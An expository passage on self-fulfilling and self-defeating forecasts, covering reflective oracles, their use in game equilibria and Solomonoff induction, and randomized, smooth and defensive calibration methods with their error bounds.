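These results concern a single stable model. A forecaster who may switch at random between several models has an easier task, because the mixture has to be stable only on average. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss eventually becomes nearly as low as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, can find an approximately stable mixture. The forecaster runs the algorithm for T rounds and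 then picks one of the T resulting models at random each time. The departure from stability is at most the algorithm's average regret, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and faster for many common ones. The proof makes no assumption about how people react, so the result also holds for school cutoffs.

The threshold contrarian shows how much weaker this kind of stability is. Suppose the forecaster retrains on the whole history, so that each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. If the first forecast is 0, the sequence runs

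0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

The event happens exactly when the forecast is 1/2 or less. In the long run it happens half the time, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. Yet every forecast in the sequence differs from the true probability by at least 0.5.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, had already proved a similar result for yes-or-no events in which the forecast affects the outcome but not the other information about a person. His method also picks at random from a list of earlier prediction rules and needs no continuity. Its error falls in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. He presents it as an answer to the question Morgenstern raised in 1928, since it supplies the efficient procedure the existence proofs of 1954 lacked.

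Perdomo also shows how poor the resulting forecasts can be. In his example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average. The event's probability is then always close to 0.5, so the forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster who always announced 0 would be off by one percentage point every time, but would have an average squared error of only 0.01.

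## Predictors that answer at random

The threshold contrarian defeats every exact number a predictor can announce. One way out is for the predictor to answer only yes or no to a question such as "Is the chance of green above 0.5?", and it may answer at random if the chance is exactly 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues formalized this idea as the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions about computer programs. The programs may consult the same device, and some use its answer to do the opposite.

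### What a reflective oracle answers

The programs in question can toss coins of any rational bias and can call the oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle returns 1 to state that M's chance of outputting 1 is at least p, and 0 to state that it is at most p. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

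- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability equals p, both answers are true, and O may return either with any probability. Separate calls are independent, so a program that repeats a query gets a fresh random answer. A list of the probability that O returns 1 on each query therefore describes O completely.

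M's chance is defined for M running with O itself, so it may depend on O's answers. Those answers depend in turn on M's chance, which makes a reflective oracle a kind of fixed point.

### The liar program

The liar program, M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to a query about M. Let x be the probability that O returns 1 to this query. M outputs 1 when O returns 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

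- If x is below 0.5, M's chance is above 0.5. O must then return 1 every time, which makes x = 1.
- If x is above 0.5, M's chance is below 0.5. O must then return 0 every time, which makes x = 0.
- If x = 0.5, M's chance is exactly 0.5, so O may return either answer, and a fair coin is allowed.

Only x = 0.5 is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

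M always outputs the opposite of the bit it receives, yet the oracle O is never wrong. An answer of 1 means that M's chance of outputting 1, before O tosses its coin, is at least 0.5. This is true even though M will then output 0. After the toss, anyone who sees O's answer knows what M will output.

With a threshold of 0.8, the program is M = 1 − O(M, 0.8). It still outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, which must equal 0.8 by the same reasoning, so the oracle returns 1 with probability x = 0.2. For a threshold t, the oracle returns 1 with probability 1 − t.

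This program is the threshold contrarian discussed earlier. By Kakutani's theorem, a forecast of exactly t can be correct for it, provided that something makes the event happen with probability t, as the oracle's coin does here.

### Programs that ask more than once

The oracle's random answers remain consistent even if a program repeats its question. Suppose M queries O(M, 0.5) ten times and outputs 0 only if all ten answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x¹⁰. This must equal 0.5, so the oracle's coin is heavily biased, with x about 0.933.

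If a program receives both answers to the same query, the chance in question must be exactly p. Suppose M repeats the query until it has received both answers and then outputs 1. If x were strictly between 0 and 1, M would be certain to output 1, so the oracle would have to return 1 every time. But then M would never receive a 0 and would run forever.

The original definition leaves out programs that may not halt. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) includes them by treating every program as if it always went on producing output. For a program M that outputs a single bit, the oracle must return 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. The oracle may count any probability that M runs forever towards either output. If the oracle always returns 1, the program that waits for both answers never outputs anything, so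 neither condition rules that answer out.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition. For each program there is a number q, equal to the program's chance of outputting 1 if it always halts. The oracle returns 1 whenever p is below q and 0 whenever p is above q. A program can therefore estimate q by asking about p = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten questions narrow q down to an interval of width 1/1024. If p equals q in one of the questions, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q from one side.

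No finite run of identical answers, though, can show whether q equals p or is only close to it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, identify this as the reason the diagonal argument fails, since a contrarian that must know its exact chance to contradict it has no reliable way to find it out.

### Why such an oracle exists

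The liar program has a consistent answer, but a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries at once, about programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues' proof that this is possible starts by arbitrarily assigning each query a probability that the oracle returns 1, and each program a probability that it outputs 1. A program paused partway through its run counts as a separate program.

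The proof then defines which revised guesses are allowed:

1. For a query (M, p), the revised answer probability is 1 if the guessed chance for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. For a program about to toss a coin, the revised chance is the average of the guessed chances after heads and after tails, weighted by the coin's bias.
3. For a program about to call the oracle, the revised chance is the same kind of average, weighted by the guessed answer probability.
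4. For a program about to take an ordinary step, the revised chance is the guessed chance of the program after that step. A program that halts gets 0 or 1, according to its output.

A guess that is one of its own allowed revisions describes a reflective oracle. For every T, the number it assigns to M is at least the chance that M has output 1 within T steps, and at most the chance that M has not output 0 by then. If M halts with probability 1, these bounds meet as T grows, so the number is M's true chance of outputting 1. The rule for queries then gives the two conditions in the definition.

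Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a guess exists. The allowed revisions always form a nonempty convex set, because when the chance equals p, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. If the oracle had to give a definite answer in that case, only 0 and 1 would be allowed, and the set would not be convex. The allowed revisions are also closed under limits. For example, if guessed chances converge to a limit above p, they eventually stay above p, so the answer probabilities eventually equal 1, and so does their limit. Since there are infinitely many queries, the proof needs Ky Fan's extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

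### Matching Pennies and Nash equilibrium

Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other in Matching Pennies. With a reflective oracle, each can predict the probability that the other will play heads or tails, but not which it will play.

Call heads 1 and tails 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' agent does not simulate its opponent, which would start an endless loop. It uses a helper program E that outputs 1 with probability

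(payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0 + 1)/2,

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent makes the single call O(E, 0.5) and takes the answer as its action.

Let a be the first player's chance of choosing heads and b the second player's. The first player wins if the pennies match, so heads wins with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b. The first player's helper program therefore outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. The second player wins if the pennies differ, so the second player's helper program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The oracle therefore makes the first player choose heads whenever b > 0.5, and the second player choose heads whenever a < 0.5. If b were above 0.5, a would be 1, so b would be 0, which is a contradiction. The other cases where a or b differs from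 0.5 fail in the same way, so a = b = 0.5.

That is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that the oracle's answers about the helper programs meet the two conditions exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Agents with more than two actions can compare the actions in pairs.

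Conversely, a game's equilibrium can supply an oracle's answers to a finite list of n queries, provided that the queries' programs ask only about queries on the list and make at most B calls each. For each query (M, p), the game has a main player who earns p for choosing 0 and, for choosing 1, an average payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. In equilibrium, the probability that this player chooses 1 is a valid probability for the oracle to answer 1. A program that calls the oracle several times needs independent answers, so the game adds B copies of each main player. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against its own auxiliary player, with payoffs that force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The game has n(2B + 1) players in all, or three for the liar program.

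Whether the agents reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how they choose as well as on the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory, which means they evaluate each action by what would happen if they took it and everyone else's behavior stayed the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two copies of such an agent would defect, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

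*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also builds on reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, so two copies can cooperate. These agents provably converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behavior correlates with others'.

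### Keeping the coin out of reach

The solution depends on the oracle randomizing independently on each call. Suppose it gave everyone the same answer to the same query. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants a mismatch could then make the query that decides the other player's move, see the answer, do the opposite, and win every round. With independent calls, that player's query gives the same answer as the original only half the time, so the player gains nothing.

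If a program had an advance recording of the oracle's random digits, the oracle would be deterministic to that program, and the liar argument would apply again.

The subject must be unable to calculate the coin's bias, even if the coin toss itself is hidden. Suppose a program could compute, without calling the oracle, the probability that O returns 1 to a query about that very program with p = 0.5. It outputs 0 if this probability is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The program tosses no coins, so its chance of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and the oracle must give the corresponding answer with certainty. But the program then outputs the opposite of that answer, which is a contradiction. No program can therefore compute the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle, even roughly, since the argument still holds if the computed probability is off by up to a third.

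Leike and colleagues proved that a weaker kind of computation is still possible. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer probability, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, their algorithm assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether any answer already violates a condition. If none does, it adds the next query and uses finer probabilities. Otherwise, it backtracks and tries another assignment. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so the probabilities for early queries eventually settle.

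Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that the outputs assigned to programs that never halt are so loosely constrained that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle.

A bounded reflective oracle avoids infinite computation by covering only programs that finish within a time limit and ask only about programs under the same limit. If the list of programs is finite, each program's chance of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, and an ordinary computer can search for a consistent solution. The search takes far longer than the programs' time limit, and it must exceed that limit because a program that could finish the search in time could also contradict the result. A fast general method is unlikely to exist, because it would also find Nash equilibria, which is thought to be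 hard.

### Choosing among oracles

The program M = O(M, 0.5) outputs whatever the oracle returns. The probability that M outputs 1 can consistently be 0, 0.5 or 1, so different reflective oracles can give it different values. The two conditions don't determine which oracle to use.

The choice of oracle matters even more when several agents need to use the same one. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will avoid a collision only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, and another makes both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they crash, though either oracle would have been correct if both had used it. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players share an oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

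### Players who learn about each other

So far the agents have known the game and each other's programs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with only a probability distribution over what their opponents might do and update it as they play. They proved in 1993 that such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game if each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others really use.

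Large sets of strategies that meet this requirement are hard to find, because a strategy that responds optimally to every strategy in a set is usually too sophisticated to belong to it. For example, suppose each player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma considers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about those strategies is also of this kind. But Leike and colleagues point out that if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

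Reflective oracles remove this obstacle. The set of strategies that programs can compute with a given reflective oracle contains every ordinary computable strategy, and also the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Leike and colleagues published this solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues later repaired a gap in it, proving that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold and that the players therefore approach an equilibrium in known repeated games.

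Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such set could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the set there is a deterministic one whose move the random strategy makes with at least some fixed positive probability in every round. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective set violates this assumption. It includes a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears on the list, so there is a round in which this strategy has no chance of making the same move.

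Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If random real numbers slightly perturb the payoffs in Matching Pennies, a player will almost never find heads and tails exactly equally good, so the player will have no reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only computable payoffs, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations. The oracle also determines how to count programs that never halt, so it can adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions have exactly equal value. This answers the mathematical objection, but the equilibrium still depends on an exact tie that real players would have trouble maintaining.

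If the players don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player wins when the pennies match and repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. Each could do better by changing its pattern, but neither tries, because each began with a strong belief that any departure would mean earning nothing ever again. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. Players who do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium even in unknown games.

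### Learning to predict a contrarian

Kusum applies the same idea to a single predictor facing a sequence of bits. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, uses every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. This predictor is not computable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. Giving it an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for hypotheses that use that oracle needs a stronger one, and so on without end. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

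This matters when someone uses the predictor's own forecasts against it. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits depend on the forecasts of ordinary Solomonoff induction. The odd bits prevent the predictor from ever fully learning the simple rule for the even ones. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor does learn it. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. Because this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed bits can exceed the predictor's by at most a constant. The predictor's probability for the correct even bit must therefore approach 1.

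The same reasoning applies to a full contrarian. Before each bit, this program queries the oracle on whether the predictor's probability for 1 exceeds 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the forecast differs from 0.5, the true probability is 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the forecast, so the error is more than 0.5. But this program is also in the predictor's class, and the same kind of bound makes the expected sum of squared errors finite. With probability 1, then, such large errors happen only finitely many times. After the last one, the forecast is exactly 0.5 on every round, and the oracle's coin decides each bit.

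The predictor ends up with correct probabilities but cannot guess the next bit better than chance. A threshold contrarian that could read the forecast directly would still defeat the predictor, because it would respond deterministically to a forecast of exactly 0.5.

### When the subject tosses the coin

The randomness could instead come from the subject. If the red and green box ignores its dial and tosses a fair coin, its reaction function is constant at 0.5. The predictor can then publicly announce 0.5 and be right without an oracle, even if the box reads the announcement exactly.

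The subject's coin does make the outcome harder to guess. A silent observer can predict a deterministic contrarian, but nobody can predict the flip of a hidden fair coin better than chance.

| Situation | The predictor's answer, taken as a guess at the outcome | A silent observer's guess, made before any coin toss | The predictor's statement about the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic contrarian, deterministic predictor | Always wrong | Always right | Always wrong |
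| Liar program with threshold 0.5, reflective oracle | Always wrong | Right half the time | Always right |
| Subject that always tosses a fair coin | Right half the time | Right half the time | Always right, if it is 0.5 |

Randomizing therefore doesn't help a predictor guess what the liar program will do. It only makes it possible to state the program's chances correctly, which is no use to a customer who wants to know whether the light will be green.

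A little randomness in the subject may not be enough to create a self-consistent prediction. Suppose the box tosses a fair coin a fraction r of the time and otherwise acts as a threshold contrarian. The chance of green is then 1 − r/2 if the dial is below t, and r/2 if it isn't. With t = 0.8 and r = 0.5, announcing 0.75 is correct, because the dial is below 0.8 and the chance of green is therefore 0.75. But for the same t, every announcement is wrong if r is 0.4 or less. With t = 0.5, a correct announcement exists only if r = 1, when the box's behavior doesn't depend on the forecast.

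## Random forecasts and the test of calibration

A reflective oracle gives the right probability every time, but no program can compute its answers. A forecaster with an ordinary computer can aim for the easier goal of being right on average over many forecasts. One wet day doesn't show that a 30 percent forecast of rain was wrong, but the forecasts are faulty if it rains on 60 percent of the days with that forecast.

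This standard is calibration: among the occasions with forecast p, the event should happen in about a fraction p of them. Suppose there are T rounds. In round t the forecaster announces a probability pₜ, and the outcome yₜ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let n(p) be the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. The calibration error is

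Σ |m(p) − p·n(p)|,

summed over all the forecasts used. A forecaster is calibrated if this error divided by T tends to 0. The aim is a method that stays calibrated whatever happens, so researchers imagine an opponent who chooses the outcomes to spoil the forecaster's record.

### A sequence for every deterministic forecaster

The statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid each showed in 1985 that no deterministic method can succeed. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) presents the construction in a form where the event happens in round t exactly when pₜ is below 0.5. The forecaster therefore faces the threshold contrarian in every round.

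As before, every forecast is off by at least 0.5. All rounds with the same forecast have the same outcome, so the errors can't cancel. The calibration error is therefore at least T/2.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, point out that the opponent doesn't have to hear the forecast first, because it can compute a deterministic forecast from the past record. A second forecaster could do the same and predict the opponent's sequence perfectly, so although each deterministic method fails on some sequence, they don't all fail on the same one.

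### Hiding the draw

If the forecaster may randomize, the result changes. In 1998 Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can be calibrated against every opponent. The order of moves in each round is essential:

1. The forecaster looks at the past record and sets the odds of announcing each possible number.
2. The opponent, who knows the record, the method and therefore the odds, chooses the outcome.
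3. The forecaster draws a number according to the odds, and both the forecast and the outcome become public.

The opponent may react to every earlier draw but must not have access to the current one. The same restriction applies to the subject of a reflective oracle's predictions.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sets out one proof, which uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If a player can hold the loss to some level whenever the opponent reveals its randomized plan first, that player also has a randomized plan that holds the loss to the same level whatever the opponent does. If the opponent had to reveal its plan, the forecaster could calculate the event's chance in each round and announce the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over many rounds, the event's frequency in the rounds given a particular forecast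 would end up within about 1/k of that forecast. By the theorem, some randomized plan does equally well when the opponent reveals nothing.

The proof doesn't provide a usable plan, because for t rounds the forecaster would have to mix (k + 1) raised to the power 2ᵗ − 1 deterministic plans. With k = 10 and ten rounds, that number has more than a thousand digits.

### Forecast hedging

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a much simpler method for yes-or-no events. The forecaster uses only the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and keeps a running gap for each grid point x,

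G(x) = m(x) − x·n(x).

The gap is positive if the event has happened more often than the forecasts of x implied, and negative if it has happened less often. In each round the forecaster does the following:

1. If some grid point has a gap of zero, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring grid points such that the lower one, c₁, has a positive gap and the upper one, c₂, has a negative gap.
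3. Announce c₁ or c₂ at random, with odds inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

Such neighbours always exist in step 2. The event's frequency can't be below 0 or above 1, so the gap can't be negative at 0 or positive at 1. Its sign must therefore change from plus to minus somewhere between them.

To see why this works, take the sum of all the squared gaps as a measure of how bad the record is. Announcing c changes G(c) by y − c, so it changes the sum by

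2G(c)(y − c) + (y − c)².

The second term is at most 1 and matters little in the long run, since gaps can grow in proportion to T. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances of announcing c₁ and c₂. The odds in step 3 make q₁G(c₁) + q₂G(c₂) = 0, and the first term then has the average value

2q₁G(c₁)(c₂ − c₁).

The outcome y has dropped out. Whatever the opponent chooses, the expected first term is the same.

Suppose the gap is +3 at 0.4 and −1 at 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4. If the event happens, the first term averages 2(¼ × 3 × 0.6 − ¾ × 1 × 0.5) = 0.15. If it doesn't, the average is also 2(−¼ × 3 × 0.4 + ¾ × 1 × 0.5) = 0.15. A forecaster who announced 0.4 for certain would risk an increase of 3.6.

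The formula also shows why two neighbouring grid points are enough. Randomizing between any positive gap and any negative one would cancel the opponent's influence. The remainder is proportional to the distance c₂ − c₁, so the two numbers should be as close together as possible. Randomizing between 0 and 1 would leave a remainder ten times as large as randomizing between 0.4 and 0.5.

A slight variant uses the average error at each grid point instead of the total gap. It guarantees a long-run average calibration error of at most 1/(2N), which is half a percentage point when N = 100. Foster and Hart note that no method on this grid can guarantee less. V'yugin proved a related limit for any forecaster whose possible numbers are at least Δ apart. An opponent can prevent the event whenever the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number above 0.5, and make it happen otherwise. The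 average error then stays at Δ/4 or more, either for the forecasts above 0.5 or for the others. The forecaster has to keep refining the grid to bring the error to zero.

The forecaster only balances new errors against old ones, without considering the weather or any other cause of the event. Foster and Hart therefore suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name.

### Pooling nearby forecasts

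Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 percent as unrelated. In an example from Foster and Hart, a forecaster announces 30.01 percent on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99 percent on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Both forecasts are far off, but the two groups of days together contain 90 rainy days out of 300, or exactly 30 percent.

The ordinary calibration error can also jump when the forecasts barely change. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who always announces 0.5 when the event happens in exactly half the rounds, so the calibration error is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every round forms its own group and the error jumps to about T/2 over T rounds.

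Smooth calibration removes this jump by giving similar forecasts similar weights. Let w be a function from forecasts to weights between −1 and 1, which changes by at most d when the forecast changes by d. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that

Σ w(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

can take for any such w. Errors in opposite directions at 0.2999 and 0.3001 now nearly cancel.

A forecaster can pass this weaker test without any randomness, as Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed in 2004 for a closely related version. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give a short argument that treats a test as a gambler. Before each forecast, the gambler states his stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, with a negative stake meaning a bet against the event. He then wins S(p)(y − p). If the event happens too often after forecasts near 0.3, a gambler who bets on it after each such forecast will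 grow rich. Forecasts that never let such gamblers grow rich are therefore calibrated.

If S is continuous, the forecaster can always stop the gambler from winning. There are three cases:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p, and nobody wins anything.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The gambler has backed an event at odds that can't pay.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0, for the same reason.

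The intermediate value theorem rules out any other case. The argument holds whichever outcome the opponent chooses, so the opponent can hear the forecast first. Many gamblers can also pool their stakes into one continuous S, which lets the forecaster guard against all of them at once.

In a simplified algorithm from the same paper, the forecaster chooses p so that the past errors, weighted by how close each past forecast was to p, add up to zero. The weights follow a bell curve, exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²). Suppose σ = 0.1, the first forecast is 0.5, and the opponent is the threshold contrarian. The forecasts then begin

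0.5, 0, 0.28, 0.42, 0.56, …

Vovk and colleagues point out that against this opponent the defensive forecasts must tend to 0.5. Each forecast still misses the outcome by about 0.5, but the errors of forecasts above 0.5 balance those of forecasts below it, and nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can detect the miscalibration.

Smooth calibration guarantees more when the public is less hostile. Foster and Hart consider outcomes that are a fixed continuous function f of the forecast. Forecasts close to p then produce outcomes close to f(p), so the two can match on average only if f(p) is close to p. Most of the forecasts must therefore be approximately self-consistent. Smooth calibration takes more computation than ordinary calibration when there are many outcomes, because a method that achieves it against an opponent who hears the forecast can find fixed points of arbitrary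 continuous functions, a PPAD-type problem. Ordinary calibration with a hidden draw needs only the minimax theorem, which reduces each round to a linear program.

### Rounding at random

Kakade and Foster also found that a deterministic, smoothly calibrated forecast needs very little randomness to pass the ordinary calibration test. The forecaster computes the forecast p and then rounds it at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that make the average equal to p. On a grid of tenths, 0.53 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3.

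Let wᵢ(p) be the chance that p rounds to the grid point i/N. It is 1 when p equals i/N, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring grid points, and stays 0 beyond them. If the outcomes don't depend on the rounding, the expected gap at i/N is

Σ wᵢ(pₜ)(yₜ − i/N) = Σ wᵢ(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) + Σ wᵢ(pₜ)(pₜ − i/N).

The first sum on the right is small compared with T because the original forecasts are smoothly calibrated and wᵢ varies continuously. In the second sum, rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/N. The rounded forecasts therefore pass the ordinary test up to an average error of about 1/N. With enough rounds, the actual draws come close to their expected values.

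The function wᵢ can serve either as the checker's weights for pooling forecasts or as the forecaster's probabilities for rounding them, and only one of the two is needed. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proves a general version. He takes a gambler whose stakes may jump as the forecast changes, blurs the stakes until they are continuous, finds a forecast that is safe against the blurred stakes, and uses the blurring weights as the probabilities for a random forecast. The possible forecasts in a round can be as close together as the forecaster likes, and two are enough for a yes-or-no event.

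### When the event follows the announced number

The substitution fails if the event can depend on the result of the coin toss. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance, and the threshold contrarian reads the number before acting. Over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster will announce each number about 500 times. The event will happen every time the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51, so each forecast is wrong by 0.51. Across all rounds, however, the forecasts average about 0.50 and the event happens about half the time.

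The problem barely affects the result of the smooth test. The test's weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02, so over 1,000 rounds the smooth calibration error is about 255 × 0.02, or 5, compared with an ordinary calibration error of 510.

If the contrarian had to act before the draw, it could not base its choices on which of the two numbers was drawn, so the rounds with the event would be spread evenly over both. If the event happened half the time, each forecast would be wrong by only 0.01. If the contrarian began to favor one outcome, a hedging forecaster would respond to the growing errors by changing the odds or moving to other grid points.

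| | Checker separates 0.49 from 0.51 | Checker pools them |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent acts before the draw | A random method can pass, a deterministic one can't | Both can pass |
| Opponent reads the announced number | Neither can pass | Both can pass |

Randomizing announcements therefore helps only if the world can't react to the draw, or if the checker can't tell neighbouring forecasts apart. Even in the second case, randomizing isn't necessary, because a forecaster who alternated between 0.49 and 0.51 would have the same record.

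A published election forecast belongs in the bottom row of the table, because voters react to the number they read, not to the odds used to choose it. The usefulness of the pooled record then depends on how people act on the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds one half would be wrong every day under the 0.49 and 0.51 forecasts, while someone who always took one would be wrong on half the days. Foster and Hart defend smooth calibration for users whose behavior changes gradually with the forecast, since they treat 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike.

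### How fast the errors shrink

With a hidden draw, Foster and Vohra's method has an expected calibration error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where this exponent comes from. A grid with m points adds about T/m in rounding error. A finer grid reduces this error but spreads the rounds over more groups, whose random fluctuations add up to about √(mT). The two errors are equal when m is T^(1/3). For a million rounds, that means 100 grid points and an error of order 10,000, or about one percentage point per round.

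Nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) then lowered it by a small, unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They related forecasting to a game in which one player points to empty cells in a row and the other fills them with plus or minus signs, erasing some of the earlier signs. The signs left at the end correspond to errors that the forecaster failed to cancel. Their proof shows that a better forecaster exists but gives no efficient way to run it. Zhang gave an algorithm in July 2026, though its running time grows roughly as T^3.5. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, about 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. If the constant factors were equal, this would reduce the error over a million rounds by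 about 5 percent.

An opponent who tosses fair coins forces an error of order √T. Dagan and colleagues raised this lower bound to T^0.54389, which holds even if the opponent fixes all the outcomes in advance. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663.

For smooth calibration, earlier work had produced a deterministic forecaster with an error of order √T, and in November 2026 Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can do better, using proof ideas that they developed partly with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Fair coins aren't enough for this proof, because a forecaster can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add little new error. Ji and Gu instead use an opponent that makes the event more likely whenever it has happened more often than forecast, and less likely in the opposite case. To correct past errors, the forecaster must then overestimate when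 the probability is high and underestimate when it is low, a pattern that a smooth test detects. If the forecaster doesn't correct enough and the total error reaches √T/3, the opponent repeats one outcome until the end so that the error can't shrink.

| Test and forecaster | Error some forecaster can guarantee | Error an opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, deterministic | Order T | At least T/2 |
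| Ordinary, random with a hidden draw | Order T^0.66294 | Order T^0.54389 |
| Smooth, deterministic or random | Order √T | Order √T |

### A weak standard of accuracy

A calibrated forecaster may know almost nothing. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who announces 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who correctly alternates between 0 and 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is lower, and therefore better, for the one who alternates. It is the sum of a calibration part, which measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days it is announced, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are on those days. Foster and Hart (2023) use the first and last forecasters below to show that calibration requires little knowledge, and Foster and Vohra add one like the second.

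| Forecasts for dry, rainy, dry, rainy, … | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second forecaster fails the calibration test but is far more useful than the first, who passes it.

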